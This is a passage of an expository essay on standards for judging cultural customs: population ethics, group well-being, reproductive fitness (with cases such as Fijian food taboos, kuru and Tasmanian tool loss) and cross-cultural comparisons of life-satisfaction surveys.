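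Critical-level views are meant to repair the total view by counting only well-being above some threshold. With a threshold of 4, A scores 200, B 250 and C 120, so B overtakes A. But lives that are worth living and fall below the threshold count against an outcome. Adding 100 people at 3 lowers the total by 100 points, whereas adding ten people at −5, whose lives are much worse than nothing, lowers it by only 90. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the "sadistic conclusion".

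Mixed theories give weight both to total well-being and to the people a choice makes better or worse off. Jeff McMahan considers a couple deciding whether to have a third child who would be happy but a burden on the two they already have. The child's happiness is a reason to have it, and the burden on its siblings is a reason not to. Many parents think in roughly this way, but nobody has worked out a general method for weighing the two reasons.

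These disagreements matter most when population sizes differ. If two customs would lead to the same number of births, most people can agree that the one that leads to better lives is better, even if different people would live them. There is no such agreement about A and C. A fall from 200 people at 5 to 60 at 6 is a large loss on the total view and a gain on the average view, while on a person-affecting view there may be nobody who lost anything. This is part of why a smaller future population is so hard to judge.

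### Whether a group or lineage has interests of its own

All the measures above start from individual lives. But when people say a custom is good for the clan or the nation, they may mean more than that it is good for the members.

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, defends this way of talking for organised groups. He imagines a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Its employees and shareholders all gain, but the company loses assets, and it seems natural to call this bad for the company. He also argues that an organised group can adopt aims through its own decision procedures, and that these may differ from its members' aims. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, or in achieving things, such a group can have well-being.

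Wiland adds that members may benefit directly from their group's success. He imagines two cross-country runners, one on the Arkansas team and one on an opposing team, who both want Arkansas to win and enjoy it when it does. They finish in the same time, and neither affects the result. Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner is better off simply because her team is, though he admits that others may not share this intuition.

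The case against group well-being starts from the fact that groups, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. The philosopher Wayne Sumner held that "Collectivities have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals." Takahashi replies that it may be enough for some of a thing's parts to be conscious and have well-being. This condition looks designed to include groups, and he concedes that he has no complete defence of it.

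Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, try to explain why groups seem to matter in their own right, though they think groups don't. Someone who grew up in an orphanage may feel that she owes it gratitude even after everyone who looked after her has left, so the debt can't be only to those people. They answer that a group's members have their own interest in taking part in successful group action, and that to respect this interest, people must treat organisations as having certain claims.

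Language and religion seem to fit this explanation well. Nobody can enjoy a shared language alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* points out that the interest in it can still belong to the several people who speak it. *Group rights and shared interests* disputes part of this, arguing that members' interests cannot justify genuine group rights unless the group also has an irreducible interest of its own. A sceptic could accept this argument and conclude that there are no genuine group rights.

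Even if Takahashi is right about companies, it would not follow that cultures have interests. A monastery or a clan with a council can make decisions, but the speakers of a language usually have no procedure for deciding anything together. The legal philosopher Miodrag Jovanović holds that national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups have value independent of what they do for their members, but something can be valuable without having interests. A painting may be worth preserving, though nothing is good or bad for the painting itself. Whether a culture's survival has this kind of value is a separate question from whether the culture has interests.

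Lineages are a harder case still, because most of their members are dead or unborn. The closest parallel is probably *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species*, which distinguishes supporting a species' survival and functioning from promoting its members' total welfare, and defends a third option, the common good of the members taken together. Only the survival reading gives a lineage an interest clearly separate from its members' welfare, and it is unclear why survival should count as a benefit to the lineage. Wiland gives the theory that a group is better off the bigger it is as an example of an obviously implausible view. Using the number of descendants to measure how well a lineage is doing comes close to that theory.

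Many people want their family line to continue, and a custom that ends it may disappoint them badly. That disappointment harms them, and an observer can count it along with the other things that happen to them.

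## Measuring by reproductive fitness

The fitness standard measures a custom by how many descendants its carriers can expect to leave. Much of its appeal is that an observer can count births and deaths without asking anyone what makes life worth living. It is harder to explain why leaving many descendants is good for the people who leave them.

### What makes a custom maladaptive

Much of the work on harmful customs in this sense comes from dual inheritance theory, which holds that people inherit both genes and culture and that the two can evolve in different directions. Two books of mathematical models founded the theory: *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), by the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, and *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson.

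As in biology, a variant is maladaptive if it lowers expected fitness compared with an available alternative. An observer has to average over many carriers in the same surroundings, because a couple can follow an excellent custom and still lose all their children to measles. She counts children who live long enough to have children themselves, and she may also have to count help to relatives. A niece carries on average half as many copies of a woman's genes as a daughter does, so an unmarried aunt who saves four nieces from a famine does as well by this measure as a woman who raises two daughters.

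One generation is often too short a period for measuring reproductive fitness. Suppose one custom gives a couple six surviving children, but the family is so poor that only two of them marry and have three children each. Another custom gives a couple three children, who all marry and have three each. The first custom produces more children but only six grandchildren, compared with nine under the second. Researchers can check whether this happens by using family records that span several generations.

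The speed of reproduction matters too. Suppose women under two customs each raise 1.5 daughters on average, but a generation takes 24 years under one custom and 30 under the other. After 120 years, a woman under the faster custom has 7.6 descendants in the female line and a woman under the slower one has 5.1. The shorter generation favours marriage at 16 over marriage at 25 as long as the population is growing. The definition doesn't specify how many generations to count, and in practice the available records usually set the limit.

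Whether a practice is adaptive also depends on what it is compared with. Marrying at 25 may be maladaptive compared with marrying at 16, but it is plainly adaptive compared with lifelong celibacy.

### Looking for a benefit first

Researchers in human behavioural ecology, a field that grew out of anthropology in the late 1970s, consider the fitness benefits of behaviour first and suspend judgement about cultural processes (Colleran 2024, *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography*). They assume that people respond to their circumstances in ways that tend to raise reproductive success. People can do this without consciously aiming to, by pursuing status or wealth, provided that those who gained them had more descendants for most of human history.

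The method has had successes. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) cites a study in which a simple evolutionary model correctly predicted which animals and plants the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, chose to pursue. The model required no information about who had taught them to hunt.

If a food taboo seems to leave pregnant women hungry, a behavioural ecologist will look for an overlooked benefit. A dual inheritance theorist will also ask whom the women learned it from, because the taboo could have spread without any benefit. Evolutionary psychologists attribute behaviour that reduces fitness to the human mind rather than to culture. They think that natural selection fitted the mind to earlier environments and that the mind "misfires" in modern ones. Boyd and Richerson summarise and partly reject this explanation in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*.

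Behavioural ecologists risk defending customs without testing their claims, a practice Edgerton complained about, while dual inheritance theorists risk calling a custom maladaptive because nobody has found its benefit yet.

### How a costly custom can spread

Children get their genes only from their parents, but they can learn from anybody. A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose that a new variant, such as staying unmarried until 30, is rare:

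- People who keep the old custom have a fertility of 1, and carriers of the new one have a fertility of 1 − s, so s is the cost.
- A child learns from a parent with probability 1 − w, and from another model, such as a teacher or a priest, with probability w.
- Carriers are over-represented among these other models by a factor of 1 + b, perhaps because people who marry late have more time to become teachers.

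Let p be the share of adults who carry the variant. Among children who learn from a parent, the share who acquire it is roughly p(1 − s), since carriers have fewer children. Among those who learn from somebody else, it is roughly p(1 + b). The share in the next generation is therefore p[(1 − w)(1 − s) + w(1 + b)]. The variant grows if the expression in square brackets is greater than 1, which simplifies to:

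wb > (1 − w)s

The left side is what the variant gains through teachers and priests, and the right side is what it loses because its carriers have fewer children to teach. With s = 0.3 and w = 0.4, b must exceed 0.45. If the share of learning from people other than parents doubles to w = 0.8, b only has to exceed 0.075. If children learn only from their parents, w = 0 and the variant never spreads, however much people admire its carriers.

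A variant that spreads when rare may not take over. With b = 0.6 and the other figures as before, it grows by 6% a generation at first. But carriers can't stay heavily over-represented among teachers once they are a large part of the population. If each carrier remains 1.6 times as likely as a non-carrier to be a teacher, the variant levels off when a third of the population has it. Average fertility is then 10% lower than before it appeared. The variant would replace the old custom completely only if b exceeded 1.8.

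This simplified illustration gives each child one parent, ignores migration, and assumes that nobody abandons the custom after noticing that it leaves them fewer descendants. It still shows that a custom can be popular even when it greatly reduces the number of descendants its followers have, and that such a custom persists most easily where children learn a lot from people outside the family. Boyd and Richerson draw the same conclusion from their more elaborate models.

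### Taboos in Fiji

Food taboos on Yasawa Island in Fiji are one of the best-documented cases of a custom that probably raises fitness. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) describes them in three villages. Reef fish are the islanders' main source of protein, and some carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain and is most dangerous in large predators. The toxin can harm a foetus and can reach a baby through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% remembered at least one episode of fish poisoning.

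Henrich and Henrich asked women about 17 foods. More than 87% reported a pregnancy taboo on the toxic kinds, such as moray eel, barracuda and shark, while fewer than 5% avoided staples such as yams and cassava. The researchers then recorded the reproductive histories of 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies. The women's chance of fish poisoning was 7% a year when they were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, just under 5% in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, and 2.7% during breastfeeding.

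Almost every woman kept the taboos, so there was no group of rule-breakers to compare them with. Henrich and Henrich admit that pregnant and nursing women may avoid poisoning for other reasons. Simply eating less is a less likely explanation, because nursing women reported craving fish and needed more food. The figures also rely on memory, and they measure poisoning, so the effect on the number of surviving children is an inference, though a reasonable one given what the toxin can do to a foetus.

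The women had learned the taboos from other people and hardly ever from experience. Most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law as a source. Almost a third named elders, and almost a quarter named "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and birth. Learning from people outside the family let a harmful variant spread in the model above, but here it probably helps keep useful taboos accurate, because a woman can correct her mother's mistakes by listening to somebody who knows more.

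Some mistaken taboos persist anyway. A minority of women also avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. The villagers see freshwater eels as similar to moray eels, and the women who avoided the freshwater ones agreed less often with the majority about other foods. Henrich and Henrich think these women had received unclear advice and extended the moray taboo by analogy.

Pregnancy taboos elsewhere can be much worse. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* reviews studies from Africa and Asia in which taboos commonly cover milk, eggs, fruit, nuts and vegetables, and links these taboos to undernourished mothers and babies. It cites *Henrich and Henrich*'s finding as an exception. A general verdict on how pregnancy taboos affect fitness would therefore be useless, because the effect depends on which foods a taboo covers and what else there is to eat.

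### Kuru among the Fore

The standard example of a custom that reduces reproductive fitness comes from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who used to eat their dead relatives as part of mourning. Some of the dead had kuru, an incurable disease that destroys the brain, and the mourners who ate infected tissue caught it. Women and children ate most of the brain, so they died in far greater numbers than men. In the late 1950s kuru killed roughly 200 people a year in a small population. The epidemic faded slowly after the Australian administration suppressed the practice.

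This custom was clearly maladaptive, since burial was an available alternative and many of the dead were women young enough to have had more children. But the harm was very hard for the Fore to detect, because symptoms could appear decades after a funeral and most people blamed sorcerers. The custom also became deadly only once the disease had entered the population, so a fitness count taken earlier might have shown no harm.

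### Lost skills in Tasmania

In Tasmania the harm, if there was any, came from the loss of useful skills. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the fullest account. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. After that, bone tools disappeared from the site. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

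To explain how a small population could lose difficult skills, Henrich built a model in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills, but their results vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally somebody surpasses the original and becomes the new person to copy. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by:

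β(0.58 + ln N) − α

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. If β = 1, skill at a hard task (α = 7) rises by 0.49 per generation among 1,000 learners and falls by 0.43 among 400. Skill at an easy task (α = 4) still improves among 400. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which bone tools disappeared while simple stone tools got slightly better. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, call the loss of complex technology in small populations the "Tasmanian effect".

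Archaeologists have disputed part of the evidence. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and later Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. Most Australian archaeologists infer that the islanders gave up fishing. Henrich reports an objection from Bassett, who argued that the Tasmanians may never have fished and that the bones came from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich answers that seal bones continue through the later layers and fish bones don't. He adds that his argument would hold even if the Tasmanians had never fished, because their failure to take up fishing on such a rich coast would still need explaining.

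Clothing is the best evidence against another objection, that people sensibly drop tools they no longer need. Southern Australians wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians, in a cool and wet climate, slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease on the rest of their bodies. It is hard to see what they gained by giving up warm clothes. Still, Henrich built the model with Tasmania in mind, so its agreement with the Tasmanian record is weak support for it.

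It is not clear that the Tasmanians were worse off by the fitness standard. If nobody on the island could still sew a warm cloak, the cloak was no longer an available alternative. Their numbers also can't have been falling for long, since they lasted about ten thousand years. In any population that stays the same size, parents on average replace themselves, whether they have 24 tools or 400. Poorer technology may mean that fewer people live on the same land, with no difference in the number of surviving children per couple. So fitness is a good measure for comparing two customs within one population, but a poor one for comparing two peoples whose numbers are stable.

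### Rogers's paradox

Rogers showed that culture need not raise fitness on the whole, even though natural selection produced the human capacity for it. He imagined a species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment where one of two behaviours is right at any time. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which one it is, at some loss of fitness. The others copy a member of the previous generation.

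Suppose the right behaviour adds 10 points of fitness, the wrong one subtracts 10, and finding out which is right subtracts 5. A snerdwump that learns for itself always ends up with 5 points. In each generation there is a 20% chance of an upheaval, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. The first copier therefore has an 80% chance of getting 10 points and otherwise averages 0, which gives it an expected fitness of 8. This is more than a learner's 5, so copying spreads.

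But as copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. When three quarters of the population copies, a copier can expect only 5 points. Neither strategy then has an advantage, so copying stops spreading. The population's average is 5 points, the same as before anybody copied. Selection has produced a form of culture that doesn't benefit the species, even though each early copier gained from it.

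Rogers thought human culture was obviously adaptive, given the range of habitats people have colonised, so he asked what people do that snerdwumps, the imaginary creatures in his model, don't. His suggestions include copying those who do well, improving what they copy, and choosing between copying and learning for themselves according to how good the available information is.

The paradox persists even when the population has several age groups, according to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, which also relays a more general result that culture raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* explains why sharing alone is not enough. An Inuit woman who invents a waterproof stitch can teach it to everyone without losing anything herself, but if copying is always easier than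 inventing, nobody has a reason to invent the next stitch.

One solution is "critical social learning", which Enquist and colleagues modelled. A critical learner copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. Suppose every snerdwump does this and loses no points by checking the result. Copying then fails only one time in ten, so the average snerdwump loses half a point to investigation and ends up with 9.5.

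This works only if the learner can tell that a behaviour has failed. People who drink useless herbal tea can't tell, and the Fore couldn't either.

### Why some harm may be unavoidable

Boyd and Richerson argue that people can't have the benefits of culture without taking on some maladaptive beliefs. Many animals learn from each other, including rats, pigeons and octopuses, but Boyd and Richerson (1996) note that these animals mostly learn things they could have worked out alone. People accumulate improvements over generations until they have something no one person could invent.

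Their favourite example is the Arctic kayak. It could weigh less than 15 kg and still cross rough, freezing seas. Its builder had to get the frame, joints and skins right, and a mistake could drown him. A young Aleut could try one or two changes to his father's design, but he could never test all the combinations. His best option was to copy nearly everything and trust that earlier builders had reasons for their choices.

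A person who accepts what his elders say about kayaks without being able to check it will also accept their bad ideas, such as beliefs about witches. Boyd and Richerson compare this to the human dislike of bitter tastes, which keeps people away from many poisons but misses some and puts them off some good foods. The burden of a more accurate sense of taste would outweigh its benefits. They suggest that the tendency to adopt dangerous beliefs "may be the price we pay" for cumulative culture.

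They expect people to stick most closely to custom where it is hard to try an alternative and see the result. Family life is an example, because a woman can't marry at both 16 and 25 and compare the results.

Some evolutionary psychologists think culture does less harm to fitness, because human minds supply much of its content and so filter what people can learn. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, for instance, argues that Fang children in Cameroon and Gabon don't need to be told that ghosts can see and have desires, because they assume this of any thinking being. Boyd and Richerson accept that such filters exist, but reply that people cannot have evolved one specific to kayaks. The same is presumably true of most customs that differ from place to place.

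Even if Boyd and Richerson are right about the general tendency to copy, that doesn't justify any particular custom. The Fore, for example, stopped eating their dead without losing any of their farming skills. Nor can we tell from the argument how much harm copying causes. Measuring that would take a survey of customs like the one Edgerton said anthropologists had never done.

### Why carriers should care

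A carrier may learn from all of this how many descendants to expect and still have no reason to want them. Many people do want children, but that is different from wanting fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks parents whether they fundamentally care that their children have genomes. Most would probably say they care about the children themselves. Few people envy a man who fathers 200 children by donating sperm and never meets any of them, though his fitness is very high.

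A custom can also raise fitness while making people suffer. If marrying at 16 instead of 25 gives a woman two more surviving children, the earlier marriage is better by this standard, even if she hates her life and wishes she had stayed at school. She passes on more copies of her genes, but genes can't enjoy the result.

In *Our Big Oops*, Robin Hanson grants that people may not care whether their behaviour is adaptive so long as it achieves their other goals. "But maladaptive lineages go away", he writes, and their goals disappear with them. His reply is that anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of successors needs the line to last, not that fitness is good in itself.

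This is a good argument for people with such aims. A family that wants to keep its language or religion alive for 500 years has to care about having descendants or converts. Many other aims don't depend on the distant future. Somebody who wants to relieve her neighbours' pain, or to raise one child well, can succeed even if she never has grandchildren.

Aims can also outlast a lineage by spreading to other people's children. In the model above, a variant whose carriers have no children (s = 1) still grows if wb > 1 − w. Catholic religious orders have lasted for centuries this way. The Shakers, an American sect that also forbade sex, dwindled because they attracted too few recruits. So Hanson's reply gives people a reason to care whether anyone will carry on their aims, which is different from caring about biological fitness.

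The reply also fails when the adaptive choice requires giving up the aim. If a family of freethinkers could have many descendants only by joining a strict church, it would have to give up freethinking to have them.

### Hanson's account of cultural drift

Hanson thinks the modern world has damaged the process that used to keep cultures adaptive. He compares that process to driving. A car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer quickly enough for the speed and the bends. Similarly, a culture stays adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes inside the culture.

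He believes these conditions held 300 years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly, and war, famine and disease soon removed any that went wrong. Peasant cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and elites then merged into a single world culture. The environment now changes much faster, activists deliberately change norms, and cultures hardly ever die because of peace and wealth. Differences in fertility still select between cultures, but they take centuries to have much effect.

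Hanson worries about shared norms, such as those about marriage, work and education, that are hard for one person to break. He expects these to change at random or to slide back towards older human inclinations, including laziness and living for the present. He calls both kinds of change drift, whereas geneticists use the word only for random change. He exempts technology and business methods from this worry, which individuals and firms can easily vary and which he thinks are evolving faster than ever.

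His clearest example is falling fertility. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he considers two explanations that can both be true. One is that habits that used to raise fitness now lower it, as when people pursue status through long years of education and so have fewer children. The other is that selection has become too weak to correct such habits. He asked five AI language models how much slower this correction has become, and their median answer was a factor of about 5.5. These answers are guesses and shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

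The historical half of the argument also needs more evidence. If neighbours quickly replaced any small culture that went wrong, it is odd that Edgerton found so many apparently harmful customs in small, old societies. Hanson could answer that most of these customs only slightly reduced the number of descendants, or that the worst cultures vanished before anyone could describe them. But he would need evidence of competition between groups, and of how often it removed harmful norms, to show that selection was ever as strict as he supposes.

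Other critics accept the mechanism and ask what is bad about it. According to Hanson, strict religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years, which would make them about a thousand times larger after two centuries. He expects them to replace the present world culture if this continues. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that this would be selection working exactly as it should. Hanson says he wants people to look at their culture from the outside, but he fears the loss of liberal values and several centuries with little innovation. These are losses mainly by the standards of the disappearing culture.

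In the discussion below the essay, Hanson agreed that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, and said the outside view is meant to make them notice the threat. He added that the fall of a culture this widespread would probably do damage everywhere. The critic was not satisfied, because valuing those things is part of belonging to the culture. The critic seems right. Hanson uses fitness to predict what will disappear, but judging whether that matters requires another standard.

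One commenter avoided the problem by suggesting that norms that change without selection may get worse at whatever they are for, as an organ loses its function when mutations accumulate. People would then be worse off by their own standards. But this assumes that selection for descendants used to favour norms that gave people what they wanted, which is only partly true. Selection would tend to favour a custom that keeps children alive, which nearly all parents want, but it would equally favour one that gave women ten pregnancies they did not want.

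Hanson himself seems drawn to the assumption. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he describes wanting to believe, as most people always have, that his culture "will probably do well by me" simply because it exists. He writes that he lost this trust when he learned about drift. But even the strictest selection would justify trusting only that people who lived by a culture tended to leave descendants.

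## Measuring by how people say their lives are going

The subjective well-being standard judges a culture by how its carriers feel about their own lives. Unlike a count of descendants, it measures something nearly everyone cares about. But an observer can use it to compare two cultures only if people in both understand the survey questions and use the answer options in much the same way.

### Three kinds of question

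- The Cantril ladder: respondents imagine a ladder on which step 0 is the worst possible life for them and step 10 the best, and say where they stand.
- Life satisfaction: they say how satisfied they are with their life as a whole these days, from 0 to 10.
- Daily feeling: they say whether they laughed, worried or felt sad the day before.

The first two require people to judge their whole lives, and the third records their moods. A parent who was up all night with a baby may report a miserable day but still rate their life as very good.

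The best-known ranking uses the ladder. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, averaged answers from 2023 to 2025 for 147 countries, with about 1,000 people a year in each. Finland came first with 7.76, followed by Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica, and Afghanistan came last with 1.45. Helliwell and colleagues prefer the ladder to questions about emotions because emotions depend heavily on what happened that day and vary less between countries. The ladder is steadier, but people's days may really feel fairly similar in very different countries. Gallup, the polling company that collects the data, has often put Paraguay and Panama near the top of its own reports on daily emotions, though they rank 57th and 39th on the ladder.

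VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, presented the first results of a project that plans to question the same people every year for five years. The first wave reached 202,898 people in 22 countries, mostly in 2023. They answered the ladder question, the life satisfaction question and a question about how happy they usually feel. Since the same people answered all three, Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, could compare the questions directly. Some of the averages, with each country's place among the 22, are:

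| Country | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Usual happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.20 (2nd) | 7.09 (9th) | 7.03 (11th) |
| Indonesia | 6.97 (5th) | 7.99 (1st) | 8.04 (1st) |
| United States | 6.94 (6th) | 6.86 (13th) | 7.01 (12th) |
| Japan | 5.90 (16th) | 6.03 (19th) | 6.22 (20th) |
| Kenya | 5.51 (19th) | 5.97 (20th) | 7.27 (8th) |
| Egypt | 5.04 (21st) | 7.69 (3rd) | 6.18 (21st) |

Richer countries score higher on the ladder. Its correlation with national income per head is 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation is 0.05 for life satisfaction and −0.08 for usual happiness. With only 22 countries, these figures are rough, but the difference is large enough to matter. An observer looking for a culture to learn from might pick Sweden based on the ladder and Indonesia based on either of the other questions.

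The picture of a ladder may be partly responsible. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, cite research in which people answering the ladder question thought mainly about money and status. They also compared both questions with 11 others about health, purpose, friendships and similar matters. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation with these answers in all 22 countries, so they recommend it for surveys with room for only one question. The result is impressively consistent, but people gave all these answers on similar scales in one questionnaire, and anyone who likes high numbers will tend to use them throughout. It is also reasonable for a family that can't pay its rent to think about money when judging its life.

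The same question can also produce different results in different surveys. Indonesia averaged 6.97 on the ladder in the Global Flourishing Study and 5.62 in the World Happiness Report, while Sweden's two figures are almost identical. Indonesia's difference is as large as the gap between Finland and Estonia, which ranks 46th. Gallup collected both sets of data over overlapping periods, but VanderWeele and colleagues mention season and interview method as possible reasons for such differences.

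Averaging many questions doesn't remove the problem. Indonesia, Israel and the Philippines scored highest on VanderWeele and colleagues' 12-question index, which covers happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, ranks New Zealand, Ireland and Australia highest on its own index. The studies covered different countries and years, but a composite score also depends on what its designers put into it.

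### Satisfaction in small communities with little money

National surveys provide little information about small communities that live mainly off the land or the sea. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,966 face-to-face interviews from such communities at 19 sites in 18 countries. Many of the respondents identify as Indigenous. Only 64% of the households received any cash during the study, so the researchers estimated income from the market value of lasting possessions. At most sites, the estimate was less than $1,000 per person per year.

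Life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10 across the sites. Four sites averaged more than 8, as high as the richest countries or higher, and the lowest averaged 5.1. In the World Happiness Report for 2022, by contrast, no country with an income per head below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5.

Part of this gap comes from the wording, because the national figures are ladder scores. Galbraith and colleagues note that life satisfaction questions usually produce scores 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than ladder questions, and that the difference was a full point in the latest round of the World Values Survey, another large international poll. Subtracting a full point leaves the small communities at 5.8, which is still high for their income. The right correction might be larger, though, since the difference between the two questions is greatest among the poor.

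The study is good evidence that people with very little money can be satisfied with their lives, but much weaker evidence that their cultures make them satisfied. Household wealth alone explained about 5% of the differences in respondents' satisfaction, and a model that also included each person's village explained 35%. So something that villagers share seems to matter a great deal. It could be custom, but it could also be good fishing, a nearby clinic, a recent drought, or how the local research team asked the question. Some teams explained the scale with pictures or examples, but this made no significant difference to the average.

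The sites were also not a random sample of small societies. The project was set up to study local knowledge of climate change, and it chose sites partly because researchers already had connections there. People who hated village life may have left before the interviews. To credit a custom for how people rate their lives, an observer would need to compare them with neighbours who fish the same waters and visit the same clinic but follow a different custom, and the study was not designed to do that.

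Other research gives mixed results. According to *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, earlier fieldwork found high satisfaction among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people, but data on traditional societies remain scarce. *Happy just because* reports life satisfaction only slightly above neutral among 474 adults from the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo. They mostly gave reasons when they were dissatisfied, most often about health. *Galbraith*'s average therefore doesn't show that traditional societies in general are happy. High scores can also coexist with serious harm. The people of Duddie's Branch, who were very loyal to their way of life, might well have reported high satisfaction while their children were malnourished.

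### Whether the answers are comparable

Translation is the most obvious difficulty. The word for "satisfied" may suggest delight in one language and only a lack of complaint in another. A second translator can put the question back into the original language, but this won't catch every difference in tone. A better check is to compare people who speak the same language in different countries. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart noticed that German-, French- and Italian-speaking Swiss all reported more satisfaction than the Germans, French and Italians across the border, so language alone can't explain why the Swiss report more satisfaction.

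Clerical errors can look like cultural differences too. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2018) left Egypt out of their analysis of the World Values Survey because its happiness answers seemed to be in reverse order in the public file. Egypt's third place on life satisfaction in the Global Flourishing Study may be genuine, but its ranks on three similar questions differ so much that researchers should check the translation and the data before attributing the result to Egyptian culture.

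**Response style** is a habit of using a scale in a certain way, whatever the question, such as avoiding its ends or favoring them. Japan's low scores might reflect a preference for the middle, so VanderWeele and colleagues looked at questions with only two possible answers, which have no middle. Japan scored low on those too, so avoiding extremes probably doesn't fully explain its scores. But people who think it immodest to claim a good life could give low answers to both kinds of question.

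Reference groups are the people with whom respondents compare themselves. A farmer who knows only her village may put herself on step 7, then drop to step 5 after a year of watching television about rich families, even if nothing else in her life changes. Researchers can test for differing standards with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people whose lives respondents rate on the same scale as their own. If Dutch respondents give an imaginary man a 7 and Americans give him a 5, a Dutch 7 and an American 5 may mean much the same.

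Arie Kapteyn, James Smith and Arthur van Soest used this method to compare how satisfied Dutch and American people were with their incomes. The Americans seemed clearly less satisfied, but the correction removed almost all of the difference. The method assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, and that people judge imaginary lives by the standard they apply to their own. Both assumptions are plausible for Dutch and American incomes, but it would be much harder to describe a life that means the same to a Maasai herder and a Dutch accountant. Vignettes also correct only for differences in how people report their satisfaction. If the farmer truly enjoys her life less since she began watching television, her lower answer is accurate.

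A more basic objection is that happiness scales are **ordinal**. Someone who moves from "pretty happy" to "very happy" has reported an improvement but not its size. Surveys may also miss differences in intensity among people in the same broad category, as Tim Bond told Purdue University (2019). *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) asks when such answers can show that one group is happier on average than another.

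Suppose a survey asks people how happy they are and offers three answers. Without further assumptions, we can prove that group A is happier than group B only if three conditions hold. Nobody in A can choose the bottom answer, because there is no limit to how miserable that person could be, and nobody in B can choose the top one, because that person could be limitlessly happy. The share of A choosing the top answer must also be at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle one, since everyone in B's middle might be almost happy enough to choose the top answer, and everyone in A's middle might be barely above the bottom. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including comparisons between countries, and none met these conditions.

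Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. But if the two groups differ in spread, stretching the scale can reverse the order of their averages. Let μ be a group's average and σ its standard deviation, which measures spread. If each score h really stands for an amount of happiness *e*^(*ch*), so that the steps get larger towards the top, the group with the lower average and the larger spread overtakes once *c* exceeds

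2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

We can try this on the ladder scores above by treating them as bell curves, which they only roughly are. Sweden averages 7.20 with a standard deviation of 1.76, and Mexico 7.10 with 2.11. Mexico overtakes Sweden if *c* is more than about 0.15. At that value, the step from 9 to 10 is nearly four times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Japan, with 5.90 and 2.15, overtakes Sweden only if the step from 9 to 10 is more than four million times as large as the step from 0 to 1.

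Defenders of happiness research have made much the same point. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many of the reversals require people to use the scale in implausibly uneven ways. Others recommend comparing medians, because stretching a scale doesn't change which group's middle person is happier. These replies work well for large gaps, such as the one between Sweden and Japan, but less well for small ones, such as the one between Sweden and Mexico.

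Another result is more troubling for comparisons between cultures. Where the data allowed it, Bond and Lang tested whether different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way, and they rejected that hypothesis every time. The test assumes a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so it isn't conclusive, but if its result is right, comparing medians would not help. Such doubts are old, and Happier Lives Institute's *the comparability of subjective scales* recounts how economists largely gave up on measuring feelings until interest returned in the 1970s.

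**Hedonic adaptation** is the tendency to get used to good or bad circumstances. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were hardly happier than their neighbours. The 29 people paralysed in accidents were less happy, but by less than many readers expected. If people get used to a painful custom, a survey may barely detect the harm. They may also have learnt to want little, which is a separate problem. Researchers can check for adaptation by interviewing the same people before and after a change. Richard Lucas did this with long-running household surveys and found that people who became disabled lost much of their life satisfaction and regained little of what they lost, so adaptation is far from complete.

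### Separating culture from income and institutions

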